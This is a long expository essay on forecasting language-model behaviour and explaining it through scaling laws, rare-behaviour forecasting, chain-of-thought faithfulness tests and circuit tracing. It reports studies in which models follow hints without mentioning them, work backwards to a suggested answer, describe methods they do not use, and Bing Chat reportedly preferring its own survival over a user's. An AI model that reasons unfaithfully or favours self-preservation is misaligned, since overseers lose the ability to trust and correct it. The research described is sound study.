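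The best-known successful forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a law of the form L(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c* to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used this law, without any partial results, to predict the model's final loss on a collection of the company's own code that was not in the training data. OpenAI says the prediction was highly accurate, but the report gives no figure for the error and withholds the model's size and training compute, so nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation.

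Unlike Israeli and Goldenfeld's coarse-grained rules, scaling laws have not been proved. People trust them because they have worked so far, just as people expect Langton's ant to build its highway because it has done so in past runs.

### Scores and sudden abilities

A builder who knows what loss a network will reach still doesn't know what the network will be able to do. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that networks trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if their designs differ. Builders can use this to compare designs, but not to predict which abilities come with a loss that no network has reached.

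OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, using models trained with at most 1/1,000 as much compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. The method requires an estimate of how often small models solve each problem, so it doesn't work for problems they never solve.

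*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, which means that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. (Bedau's weak emergence instead concerns deriving the behaviour of one system from its rules.) On a test of three-digit addition and similar sums, models in the GPT-3 family scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when their scores rose sharply.

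Another example was Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given at most one worked example, and its builders suggested that its design might be the reason. Google's PaLM later passed the test with a similar design and about eight times the compute. People had wrongly concluded from the flat scores that more compute would not help.

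Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers mark the answers. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If the marker gives credit only for a perfect answer, the expected score is *p*^20:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all 20 are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
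|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0001% | 10 |
| 0.70 | 0.08% | 6 |
| 0.80 | 1.2% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 12.2% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 35.8% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 81.8% | 0.2 |

The last column improves steadily, but the middle one stays near zero and then shoots up, from 12% at 0.90 to 82% at 0.99. A short test makes the jump look even sharper. On 100 questions, a model at 0.70 has a 92% chance of getting none right, so it seems to have no ability at all.

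Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of perfect answers, the jumps became smooth improvements. When they kept the strict marking but used many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the abilities other researchers had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two ways of marking, exact match and multiple choice. That figure is weaker evidence than the experiments, because it partly depends on how often BIG-Bench uses those two methods.

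### What the arithmetic doesn't explain

People often need the whole answer to be right. If the correct sum is 7,788 and a model gives 1,788, three of the four digits are right, but the answer is off by 6,000. Counting wrong digits shows the model improving smoothly, but someone deciding whether to use it wants to know when it will get the whole sum right.

Predicting the strict measure from the smooth one is harder than the table suggests, because errors in real answers aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model gets 90% of tokens right in 20-token answers. If every answer contains two mistakes, its exact-match score is 0, but if all the mistakes fall in one answer out of ten, its score is 90%. So even with a perfect forecast of accuracy per token, the exact-match score could be anywhere between 0 and 90%. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent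 Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found a similar problem on a test of unscrambling words, where the smooth measure correlated poorly with exact match.

Some sudden improvements also remain when performance is measured differently. Wei and colleagues had already pointed out that strict marking of long answers couldn't fully explain these jumps, because they also appeared on classification tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues could reply that multiple-choice marking is all-or-nothing too. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured performance on two multiple-choice exams using both the probability a model assigned to the correct option and the Brier score. Performance still began to improve only after the training loss had fallen below a threshold.

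*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared networks trained on addition from different random starting points. The networks fell into separate groups even when they were scored with a continuous measure based on the worst token in each answer. If some runs learn a skill and others don't, the average result may describe none of them, and the best possible forecast is a probability that the next run will succeed.

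Schaeffer and colleagues seem to be right about the arithmetic tasks they tested, and anyone who sees a sudden jump in performance should first check how the answers were scored and how many questions were used. Their argument is a much weaker reason to expect abilities to be predictable in general.

### How well people can forecast scores now

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study of how scores relate to loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, were too noisy, or showed no trend.

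They also found that small changes in an experiment could change the trend. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores followed a predictable trend in one study but rose and fell in another that used fewer answer choices and differed in other details. One collection of training text looked better than another for a reading test when they measured loss on web pages, but worse when they measured it on computer code.

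*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports more encouraging results with a formula that predicts scores directly from training compute, without first predicting the loss. For models with up to 6.7 times as much compute as those used in the fit, the average error was below three percentage points. However, the fit excluded any model that scored less than five points above chance, which makes it more stable but removes the part of the curve where nobody can yet tell whether an ability will appear.

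These results are compatible. A builder can probably forecast the next model's score to within a few points if scores on the test are already improving steadily, but has little to extrapolate from if every existing model scores at chance. The forecasts also span a much smaller increase in compute than OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) extrapolates over about an 18-fold increase, compared with 10,000-fold for GPT-4.

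It also cites an explanation for why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast. The scores depend only on which option the model ranks highest. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.40 is right if the other three get 0.20 each, but wrong if one of them gets 0.45. To forecast the score, we need to know how the probabilities of both the correct and the wrong options will change.

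### Rare behaviours

Even an accurate score gives little information about behavior that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. Suppose a company tries 900 queries and every reply is harmless. It can be 95% confident that fewer than about one query in 300 gets a harmful reply, but 90,000 queries could still produce up to about 300 harmful replies.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a small test by measuring how likely each query is to produce the behaviour being tested for. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can get different replies. A query's *elicitation probability* is the chance that a reply to it shows the behaviour. Even if two queries both got harmless replies in the test, this probability may be 1 in a billion for one and 1 in 10,000 for the other.

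Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large *n*, −log *Q*(*n*) falls as a power of *n*. This assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record events such as floods. The researchers fit the curve to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it to larger *n*.

For example, suppose the tenth-highest probability among 1,000 queries is 10^−6 and the highest is 10^−4. Going from one query in 100 to one in 1,000 has reduced the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. If it falls by a third again with each tenfold increase, it will be 2.67 for one query in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. The company should then expect the worst of 100,000 queries to produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time, or once in 60 tries. (Jones and colleagues fit all ten points, which is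 less sensitive to one odd value than this calculation.)

To test the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with what happened in separate samples of 10,000 to 90,000. They mostly calculated the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, because estimating the chance of any harmful reply takes many more runs.

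Their forecasts for the worst query were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 powers of ten). A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the queries, was wrong by a factor of about 250. Since 72% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have missed by an enormous amount. The method did better with more data, and 86% of its forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Underestimates make a model look safer than it is.

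A more realistic test sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

They also tried to forecast misaligned choices. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants with different jobs and personalities, then asked the assistants multiple-choice questions, such as whether to avoid being shut down. When no instructions in the test had made the bad answer more likely than not, their forecasts of its highest probability were off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. The advantage is small, and a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it would do in practice.

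A factor of ten is a large error for most purposes, but a forecast that accurate may still be enough to decide whether a company should expect a failure in its first week or not for years. The bigger limitation is that the test queries have to resemble the real ones. Someone trying to misuse a model will change tactics when one fails, and Jones and colleagues did not study this. They also made forecasts for at most a thousand times as many queries as they tested, while popular models receive billions. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) develops a more efficient way to estimate the risk of each query, and uses extreme value theory to forecast the chance that at least one of a given number of new queries will exceed a chosen level of risk. It too assumes that test queries and later ones come from the same source.

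Both methods require a finished model and a behaviour that somebody has thought to test for, so builders could not have used them to foresee emergent misalignment before anybody knew to look for it. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations.

### Could there be a theory of training?

Every forecast so far has relied on measuring some networks and extending a curve. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory will eventually let researchers calculate such results from the network's design, the data and the training procedure. They call this theory "learning mechanics", by analogy with the branches of physics that describe motion.

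Some researchers argue that trained networks are hard to predict because they are complex, not because anything about training is hidden. People who train a network know the equation that changes its weights and can record every weight at every step. Physics has often dealt with complex systems by finding laws for a few large-scale quantities. These researchers see signs of similar progress in simplified networks that people can solve exactly, in calculations for infinitely large networks, and in rules for choosing settings. They also cite scaling laws and the tendency of differently trained networks to develop similar internal representations.

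*Sharpness* is the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction. Training moves the weights downhill in steps whose size depends on the learning rate, η. In a simple bowl with curvature *s*, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − η*s*. If η is 0.02 and *s* is 90, the multiplier is −0.8, so the weights jump from side to side but get closer to the bottom. If *s* is 110, the multiplier is −1.2, and they move further away with each step. The boundary between these cases is *s* = 2/η, which is 100 here.

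Sharpness typically rises during training until it reaches about 2/η and then stays close to it, although we might expect networks either to stay well below this boundary or to fail when they cross it. Researchers have since worked out how the oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions, and their equations closely match the paths that real networks take. Unlike a fitted curve, this account explains why sharpness settles near 2/η. But the result applies most directly when every step uses all the training data, and large language models use a small batch at each step.

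Scaling laws have no comparable explanation. Simon and colleagues say a decisive test of any theory of these laws is whether it can calculate the exponents before anyone trains the networks. They say no theory can yet do this reliably in realistic settings, but they expect major progress within ten years.

Sceptics answer that people have been looking for a theory of neural networks for decades. Simon and colleagues reply that large networks are recent, and that researchers now have far more regularities to explain and can test ideas quickly. This is a fair reply to the claim that a theory is impossible, but it gives little reason to expect one soon. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a survey of existing theories, describes partial results that each depend on their own assumptions. For example, a theorem about very wide networks may explain why training succeeds but not how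 the network learns useful features.

A deeper objection is that the data is the hard part. Most researchers think the exponents depend largely on the structure of the text or images, and nobody has a good theory of that structure. Lillicrap and Kording's argument that the world can't be summarised in a page also applies here. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of data is necessary, but suggest that networks may learn mostly from a small number of statistical patterns. If so, a theory of average loss might need to describe only those patterns, even if a full account of what the network has learned would be as long as the network itself.

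The most important objection to learning mechanics as a forecasting tool is that it deals with averages by design. Its supporters aim to predict typical results accurately, not to guarantee what happens in the worst case. Even if the theory succeeds completely, a company might therefore be able to predict a model's loss but not which questions it will get wrong or whether it will help someone make a poison. Simon and colleagues accept that their theory is too low-level to deal with meaning on its own, and they expect it to work alongside interpretability research.

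## Finding the mechanism inside a trained network

A forecast of what a network will do doesn't explain how the network does it. With a language model, the simplest approach is to ask. Language models will explain any answer on request, and many recent ones write out long reasoning before they answer. Unlike MYCIN's trace, which listed the rules the program had run, a language model's explanation is more text from the same network, and it may not describe the computation behind the answer.

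### Asking the model

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer, known as a chain of thought, is better evidence of how it reached the answer than an explanation it writes afterwards. The network takes its own earlier text as input for each new token, so the reasoning can affect the answer. But the network also does a lot of computation for each token, none of which has to appear in the text. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists three ways the text can fail to show readers what the network computed. The text may justify an answer that the model had already reached. It may help the model compute without describing the computation, or it may carry information in a code that human readers don't notice.

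One common test adds a hint to a question. In the version from *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record the answer, then ask it again with an added line in which a Stanford professor favours a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers can check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

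In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test whether models mention the hints that change their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. They also trained a model in six environments that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer. The model learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the environments it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

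*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also warns that searching the text for the hint can mislead, because a model may mention a hint that did not influence its answer. This is a fair point about what "faithful" should mean, but reasoning that leaves out the cause of a wrong answer is little help to someone reading it to find out why the model chose that answer.

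Researchers have also cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it to see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same after all these changes, the model probably didn't depend on the written reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews these tests, reports that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. In one comparison it cites, models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, but the comparison covered only one kind of hint.

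In 2026 it is still hard to look up how far to trust a given model's reasoning. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure them differently, and Google DeepMind doesn't systematically include such tests in its safety reports. An outside group has tested 18 leading models, which suggests that a common standard is feasible. Until there is one, a model's stated reasoning is a good source of hypotheses about what it did, but someone has to check those hypotheses another way.

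### From a behaviour to an algorithm

The other way is to examine the network itself. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Researchers usually pick a behaviour, find the features involved and the circuit that connects them, intervene on that circuit, and write down the algorithm. For example, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

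Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku continues with "Austin". At least two mechanisms produced this answer. One path went from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, and a shortcut went straight from Dallas to Austin. Picking a behaviour like this one to explain assumes that it has a single mechanism, which was not true here.

A feature is a variable that the network computes internally, such as whether the text is about Texas. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, probably because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it is hard to identify features by looking at single neurons. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network, with 30 million artificial units, to imitate part of Haiku. Only a few hundred of these units are active on any one token. They treated each unit as a feature and named it by reading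 the texts that activated it.

This assumes that the units match the variables Haiku uses and that their names are right, and neither is certain. In *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. What a person would call one concept had split into several narrower ones, and it split further when they used more units. They also got names wrong, such as when they took a feature to mean "the sum ends in 5" when it meant "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9".

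To find the circuit, the researchers calculate how strongly each active feature affects later features and the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so they discard the weak ones. Ameisen and colleagues could usually remove nine-tenths of the features and lose only about 20% of the behaviour they had explained. This step assumes that a small part of the network produces most of the behaviour, and that only active features matter. But Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, and a familiar name switches them off. If Haiku invents a fact about somebody, it may be because these features were inactive, and the graph doesn't show inactive features unless someone adds them.

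A circuit found this way is still a hypothesis, because a feature could be active every time Haiku outputs "Austin" and have no effect on the answer. To test the circuit, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. Haiku then output "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it uses a representation of the state to produce the answer.

Interventions can hide a real mechanism or suggest a false one. If two parts of a network do the same job, removing either one may change nothing, even though both were working. Researchers also often have to push features well beyond their normal strength. In one of Lindsey's experiments, the team used six times the normal activation to turn a request for an antonym into a request for a synonym. An effect that appears only under such a push may come from a state that the network never enters by itself.

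The last step is to write down the algorithm, which here is "find the state, then find its capital". A description this short always leaves something out, in this case the shortcut from Dallas to Austin. The description deserves some trust if it predicts the results of interventions nobody has tried yet.

### A network that adds by turning

Researchers have taken this procedure furthest on very small networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied a network that does addition modulo 113. It adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracts 113 if the sum is 113 or more. For example, 60 + 70 is 130, so the answer is 17.

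The network is a single-layer version of the transformer, the design behind most language models. Its attention part moves information from the two numbers to the position where the answer appears, and 512 neurons then process it. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it suddenly got nearly all the rest right too, a delayed jump known as grokking.

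The network learned, without being given a method, to add numbers by placing them around a circle and turning. For a whole number *k*, called a frequency, each number *a* has the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. With *k* = 14, each step of one is a turn of about 44.6°, so 60 sits at 156.1° and 70 at 242.1°. These angles add up to 398.2°, which is the same direction as 38.2°, the position of 17, or 60 + 70 − 113. Subtracting 113 doesn't change the direction because 113 steps make exactly 14 full turns.

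The network stores the sine and cosine of each number's angle in a table, but it has no entry for the sum, because it doesn't yet know the sum. It can get what it needs from products of the entries it has:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

It then gives every possible answer *c* a score:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

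The score is 1 when *c* is the right answer and lower otherwise. With only one frequency, some wrong answers come very close. Eight steps at *k* = 14 make almost exactly one full turn, so 25 scores nearly as well as 17. The network avoids the confusion by adding the scores from five frequencies, which were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If we weight them equally, the scores for 60 + 70 are as follows (with totals calculated before rounding):

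| Possible answer | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer scores higher than 2.59, so the right answer has the highest score by a wide margin. The number next to the right answer scores very low, which would be strange for a person but makes sense for this algorithm.

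Nanda and colleagues found several kinds of evidence that the network works this way. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were present to any significant degree in its table of numbers, and later parts of the network used five of those. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in activity. The sum of the five cosine scores explained 95% of the variation in the network's actual scores.

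They also ran ablation tests, which remove part of a computation to see how the output changes. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the key frequencies cut the loss by 70%, so the rest had been slightly hurting performance. The neurons' activity reaches the output through ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency. Deleting only these ten raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by guessing at random among the 113 answers.

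Knowing the algorithm also let the researchers see what had happened before the sudden jump. They measured how well the partly trained network did with only its key frequencies. It had memorised its training pairs by about pass 1,400, and then built the circular algorithm gradually until about pass 9,400, while its score on new pairs hardly moved. The jump came afterwards, when training removed the memorised answers. This explains why the ability appeared suddenly, which could not be explained from the scaling curves. But the researchers needed the finished network to know which frequencies to measure, and they say they have no general way to predict when such a jump will come.

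### What that explanation left out

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, dispute Nanda and colleagues' description of the network as fully reverse-engineered. They argue that the earlier work showed what goes into the layer of neurons and what comes out, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. The only way to confirm what the layer does was to run it on every possible pair of inputs, and the resulting list of inputs and outputs does not explain the mechanism.

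They found an answer for a related network that adds modulo 59. Each neuron passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. The inputs are cosine waves, each shifted by a different angle φ, and the next layer weights each neuron's output by another wave shifted by 2φ. The shifts are spread almost evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons is like measuring the area under a curve by dividing it into thin rectangles, one for each neuron. The exact area is

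∫ ReLU[cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)] cos(*kc* + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

where the integral runs over a full circle, ReLU is the rule that sets negative numbers to zero, and *k* now includes the factor 2π/59. The right-hand side is the score that the algorithm needs. With this account, Yip and colleagues could calculate a limit on the layer's error from the weights alone, without running every pair. That is a much stricter test than checking that the outputs look right.

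Yip and colleagues' network uses a slightly different algorithm from Nanda's. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) showed that small changes in a network's design can change the method it learns. A "clock" network multiplies sines and cosines, as above. A "pizza" network finds the midpoint between the two points on the circle, then doubles its angle. If the two numbers sit on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is the centre, which has no angle. A pizza network should therefore be less confident about such pairs, which should distinguish it from a clock network. However, Yip and colleagues found that their pizza network had developed extra frequencies, at twice each key frequency, that compensated for this weakness and made its scores look more like a clock's.

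*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) claims that clocks and pizzas do the same thing at a more abstract level. The idea resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders when we divide it by several others. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. In the table above, frequency 14 narrows the answer to numbers about eight apart, such as 17, 25 and 33, and the other frequencies pick out the right one.

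Whether two networks use "the same algorithm" depends on how much detail the description keeps. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) treats this as normal. It argues that biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which is the true level, and that researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by whether it helps them explain, predict and intervene. A description must include the averaging to predict which pairs are difficult for a pizza network, but a more abstract one is enough to explain why the network needs several frequencies.

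A poor choice of description can also hide an algorithm completely. Networks can learn to multiply modulo a prime number as well as add, but when researchers analysed them with the same waves, every frequency seemed to be in use and no pattern emerged. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that these were the wrong waves. Multiplication turns into addition if we write each number as a power of the same base, because the exponents add. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3^2 and 6 is 3^3, so 2 × 6 is 3^5, which is 5. When the numbers are ordered by their exponents, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to be adding on a circle again. When researchers report that a larger network has no readable structure, they may likewise have used the wrong description.

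### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Haiku learned arithmetic from ordinary text. Ameisen and colleagues traced how it completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95 and found that it uses parallel paths.

One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. Another path handles only the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, and this leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. Haiku then combines the two results to get 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

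When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, as we would expect if the last digit now came from 9 + 9 while the size estimate stayed the same. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. Still, the last digit changed both times and the tens digit didn't, which supports the claim that Haiku computes them separately.

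The table entry for 6 and 9 was also active in texts with no explicit sum. Lindsey and colleagues found it active just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960 and volume 36 in 1995, so Haiku apparently predicts the year by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is a strong check on their interpretation of the feature, because they named it without the citation in mind.

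Lindsey and his colleagues then asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the trace showed no sign of it, and the graph for this conversation contained the same features as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process, so its explanation did not have to match its method.

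In another case, the researchers gave Haiku a problem and a suggested answer. Haiku worked backwards from the suggestion and made up an intermediate result that would lead to it, while its written reasoning looked like an ordinary calculation. The hint experiments had shown only that such reasoning omits something, but here the researchers could see what the model had done instead.

### How often tracing works

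The researchers make clear that these examples were chosen from their successes. They estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Even then, it captures only a small fraction of what the model is doing.

One reason is that they trace the substitute network, not the original. In a smaller model, the best substitute predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts, which left out tokens the original found very easy. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add correction terms that make the two agree exactly, but nobody can interpret the corrections. In one case, Haiku refused a request to write malware in scrambled spelling, but the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from because the graph for the scrambled words was almost entirely corrections.

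The method also takes the attention part of the network as given. It shows what information moved from one word to another but not why the network moved it. For example, Haiku picks option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph shows that it picked B because a feature marking the correct option was active there. The graph does not show the more interesting step of how the network determined that 1945 was correct.

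The substitute could also produce the right output through a different mechanism from the real model's, which would be more troubling. The researchers tested this by making the same small change in both networks. The effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew with each further layer. A claim that one feature drives another nearby is therefore safer than a claim about a long chain. For both kinds of claim, interventions on the real model are stronger evidence than the graph.

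### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

A researcher who finds a neat circuit in Haiku can't look up whether it is the right one. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording avoided a similar problem in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) by testing the methods of neuroscience on a system that people already understand. They simulated all 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles, while it ran the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

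Neuroscientists often study damaged brains to learn what each region does. Jonas and Kording did the equivalent with a chip running three video games, disabling one transistor at a time. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the games, and losing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. The other 385 mattered for some games but not others. The chip's circuits perform simple operations such as adding, and the games use them in different ways, so a transistor can be needed only for *Donkey Kong* without being specialized for it.

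Other methods did little better. The activity of some transistors varied with the brightness of the picture, although none of them was designed to represent brightness. A statistical summary of all the activity picked up a few real signals, such as the chip's clock. Jonas and Kording had perfect recordings and a complete wiring diagram, but their results would not have led anyone to the chip's actual design, in which separate units fetch instructions, store numbers and do arithmetic.

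Interpretability researchers have the same advantages, so the result is a warning to them too. There are some good replies, though. A game is a poor choice of behaviour because it uses almost every part of the chip. Someone who compared two single instructions, one that adds and one that doesn't, would have had a much better chance of finding the adder. A chip is also general-purpose hardware, and what makes it play *Donkey Kong* is a program in memory. Searching the transistors for the game was bound to fail. A trained network's abilities are in its weights, so a search there at least looks in the right place. (This reply is weaker for a language model that is following a long prompt, which works a little like a program.)

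The best reply is that disabling parts is a crude experiment. Swapping Texas for California tests a specific prediction about what a feature represents, as does replacing one entry in Haiku's addition table with another. Jonas and Kording's lesions tested no such prediction, but the ablations in the modular-addition network did, because the researchers already had an algorithm that implied which frequencies would matter.

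Testing methods on systems whose workings are already known still seems right, and it is easier to do now that there are hand-written networks such as the Breakout player. A method that works on a hand-written network may still fail on a trained one, whose mechanism nobody planned.

### Can anyone reverse-engineer a whole model?

Researchers disagree about whether to look for the mechanism inside a trained network. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue against it in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). A large model can take up a terabyte, and they doubt anyone could compress it into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They say years of effort have produced little of practical use, and they compare models to other complex systems, such as the weather, that scientists don't study one molecule at a time. They prefer to start from large-scale patterns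 in a network's activity and work down.

Williams and colleagues reject the charge that the field is reductionist, because a mechanism can have large parts as well as small ones. For example, "find the state, then find its capital" describes a mechanism without mentioning neurons. Their reply addresses the complaint about molecules but not the complaint about length, which Lillicrap and Kording's argument about data supports.

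A long explanation could still be useful. People can look things up in a large encyclopedia without reading all of it, and other programs could search an explanation too long for any person to finish. The argument about length rules out an account of a whole model that one person could hold in mind, but not a short account of one behaviour. The work on Haiku contains several such short accounts.

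The argument for seeking complete explanations is that partial ones fail where safety matters most. Yip and colleagues argue that a part nobody has explained could do almost anything on an unusual input, so a partial explanation can't be used to guarantee worst-case behaviour or reliably detect abnormal behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that if their own method found nothing wrong with a model, this would be only slight evidence that the model was safe, because they could easily have missed the dangerous part. They hope that better tools will close the gaps. So far the most complete explanations are of networks that do one sum, and even those took several teams and more than one attempt.

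Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, who did most of the work on modular addition, has chosen a more modest aim. Early in 2025, the team reported that a probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the network's internal activity, detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoder features, which are similar to the artificial units used on Haiku. It then cut back its work on sparse autoencoders. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) proposes starting from a practical problem, trying the simplest method first, and measuring success by whether the problem gets solved.

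This seems the right order of work for someone looking for a specific fault. A probe or a few interventions may be enough to show that a model is relying on a planted hint, even if the rest of the network stays unexplained. The unexplained part matters a great deal, though, to someone who has to show that a model has no dangerous behaviour left to find. A probe can detect only what someone has trained it to detect, and neither Anthropic's tracing nor the pragmatic approach yet offers a way to search for everything else.

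## Explaining a language model by the characters it simulates

Researchers can trace the circuits behind only some of what a language model writes. Another way to explain its output is to ask what kind of character it is writing as. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat reportedly told a user that if it had to choose between the user's survival and its own, it would probably choose its own. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains this without assuming that the model feared anything. The text it learned from is full of characters who want to stay alive, and AIs that attack people to protect themselves are common in science fiction. Once a conversation reads like such a story, a plausible next line is whatever that kind of character would say.

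During pre-training, the first stage of training, a language model learns only to predict text, most of it written by people. Representing who is speaking and what they want helps it predict the next line of a speech or a quarrel. Shanahan and colleagues call the model, together with the procedure that picks each token, a *simulator*, and they call the characters it simulates *simulacra*. They credit the idea to janus, a pseudonymous writer whose essay "Simulators" appeared in 2022. On this view, the simulator is like the laws of physics, which govern both people and rocks and have no goals.

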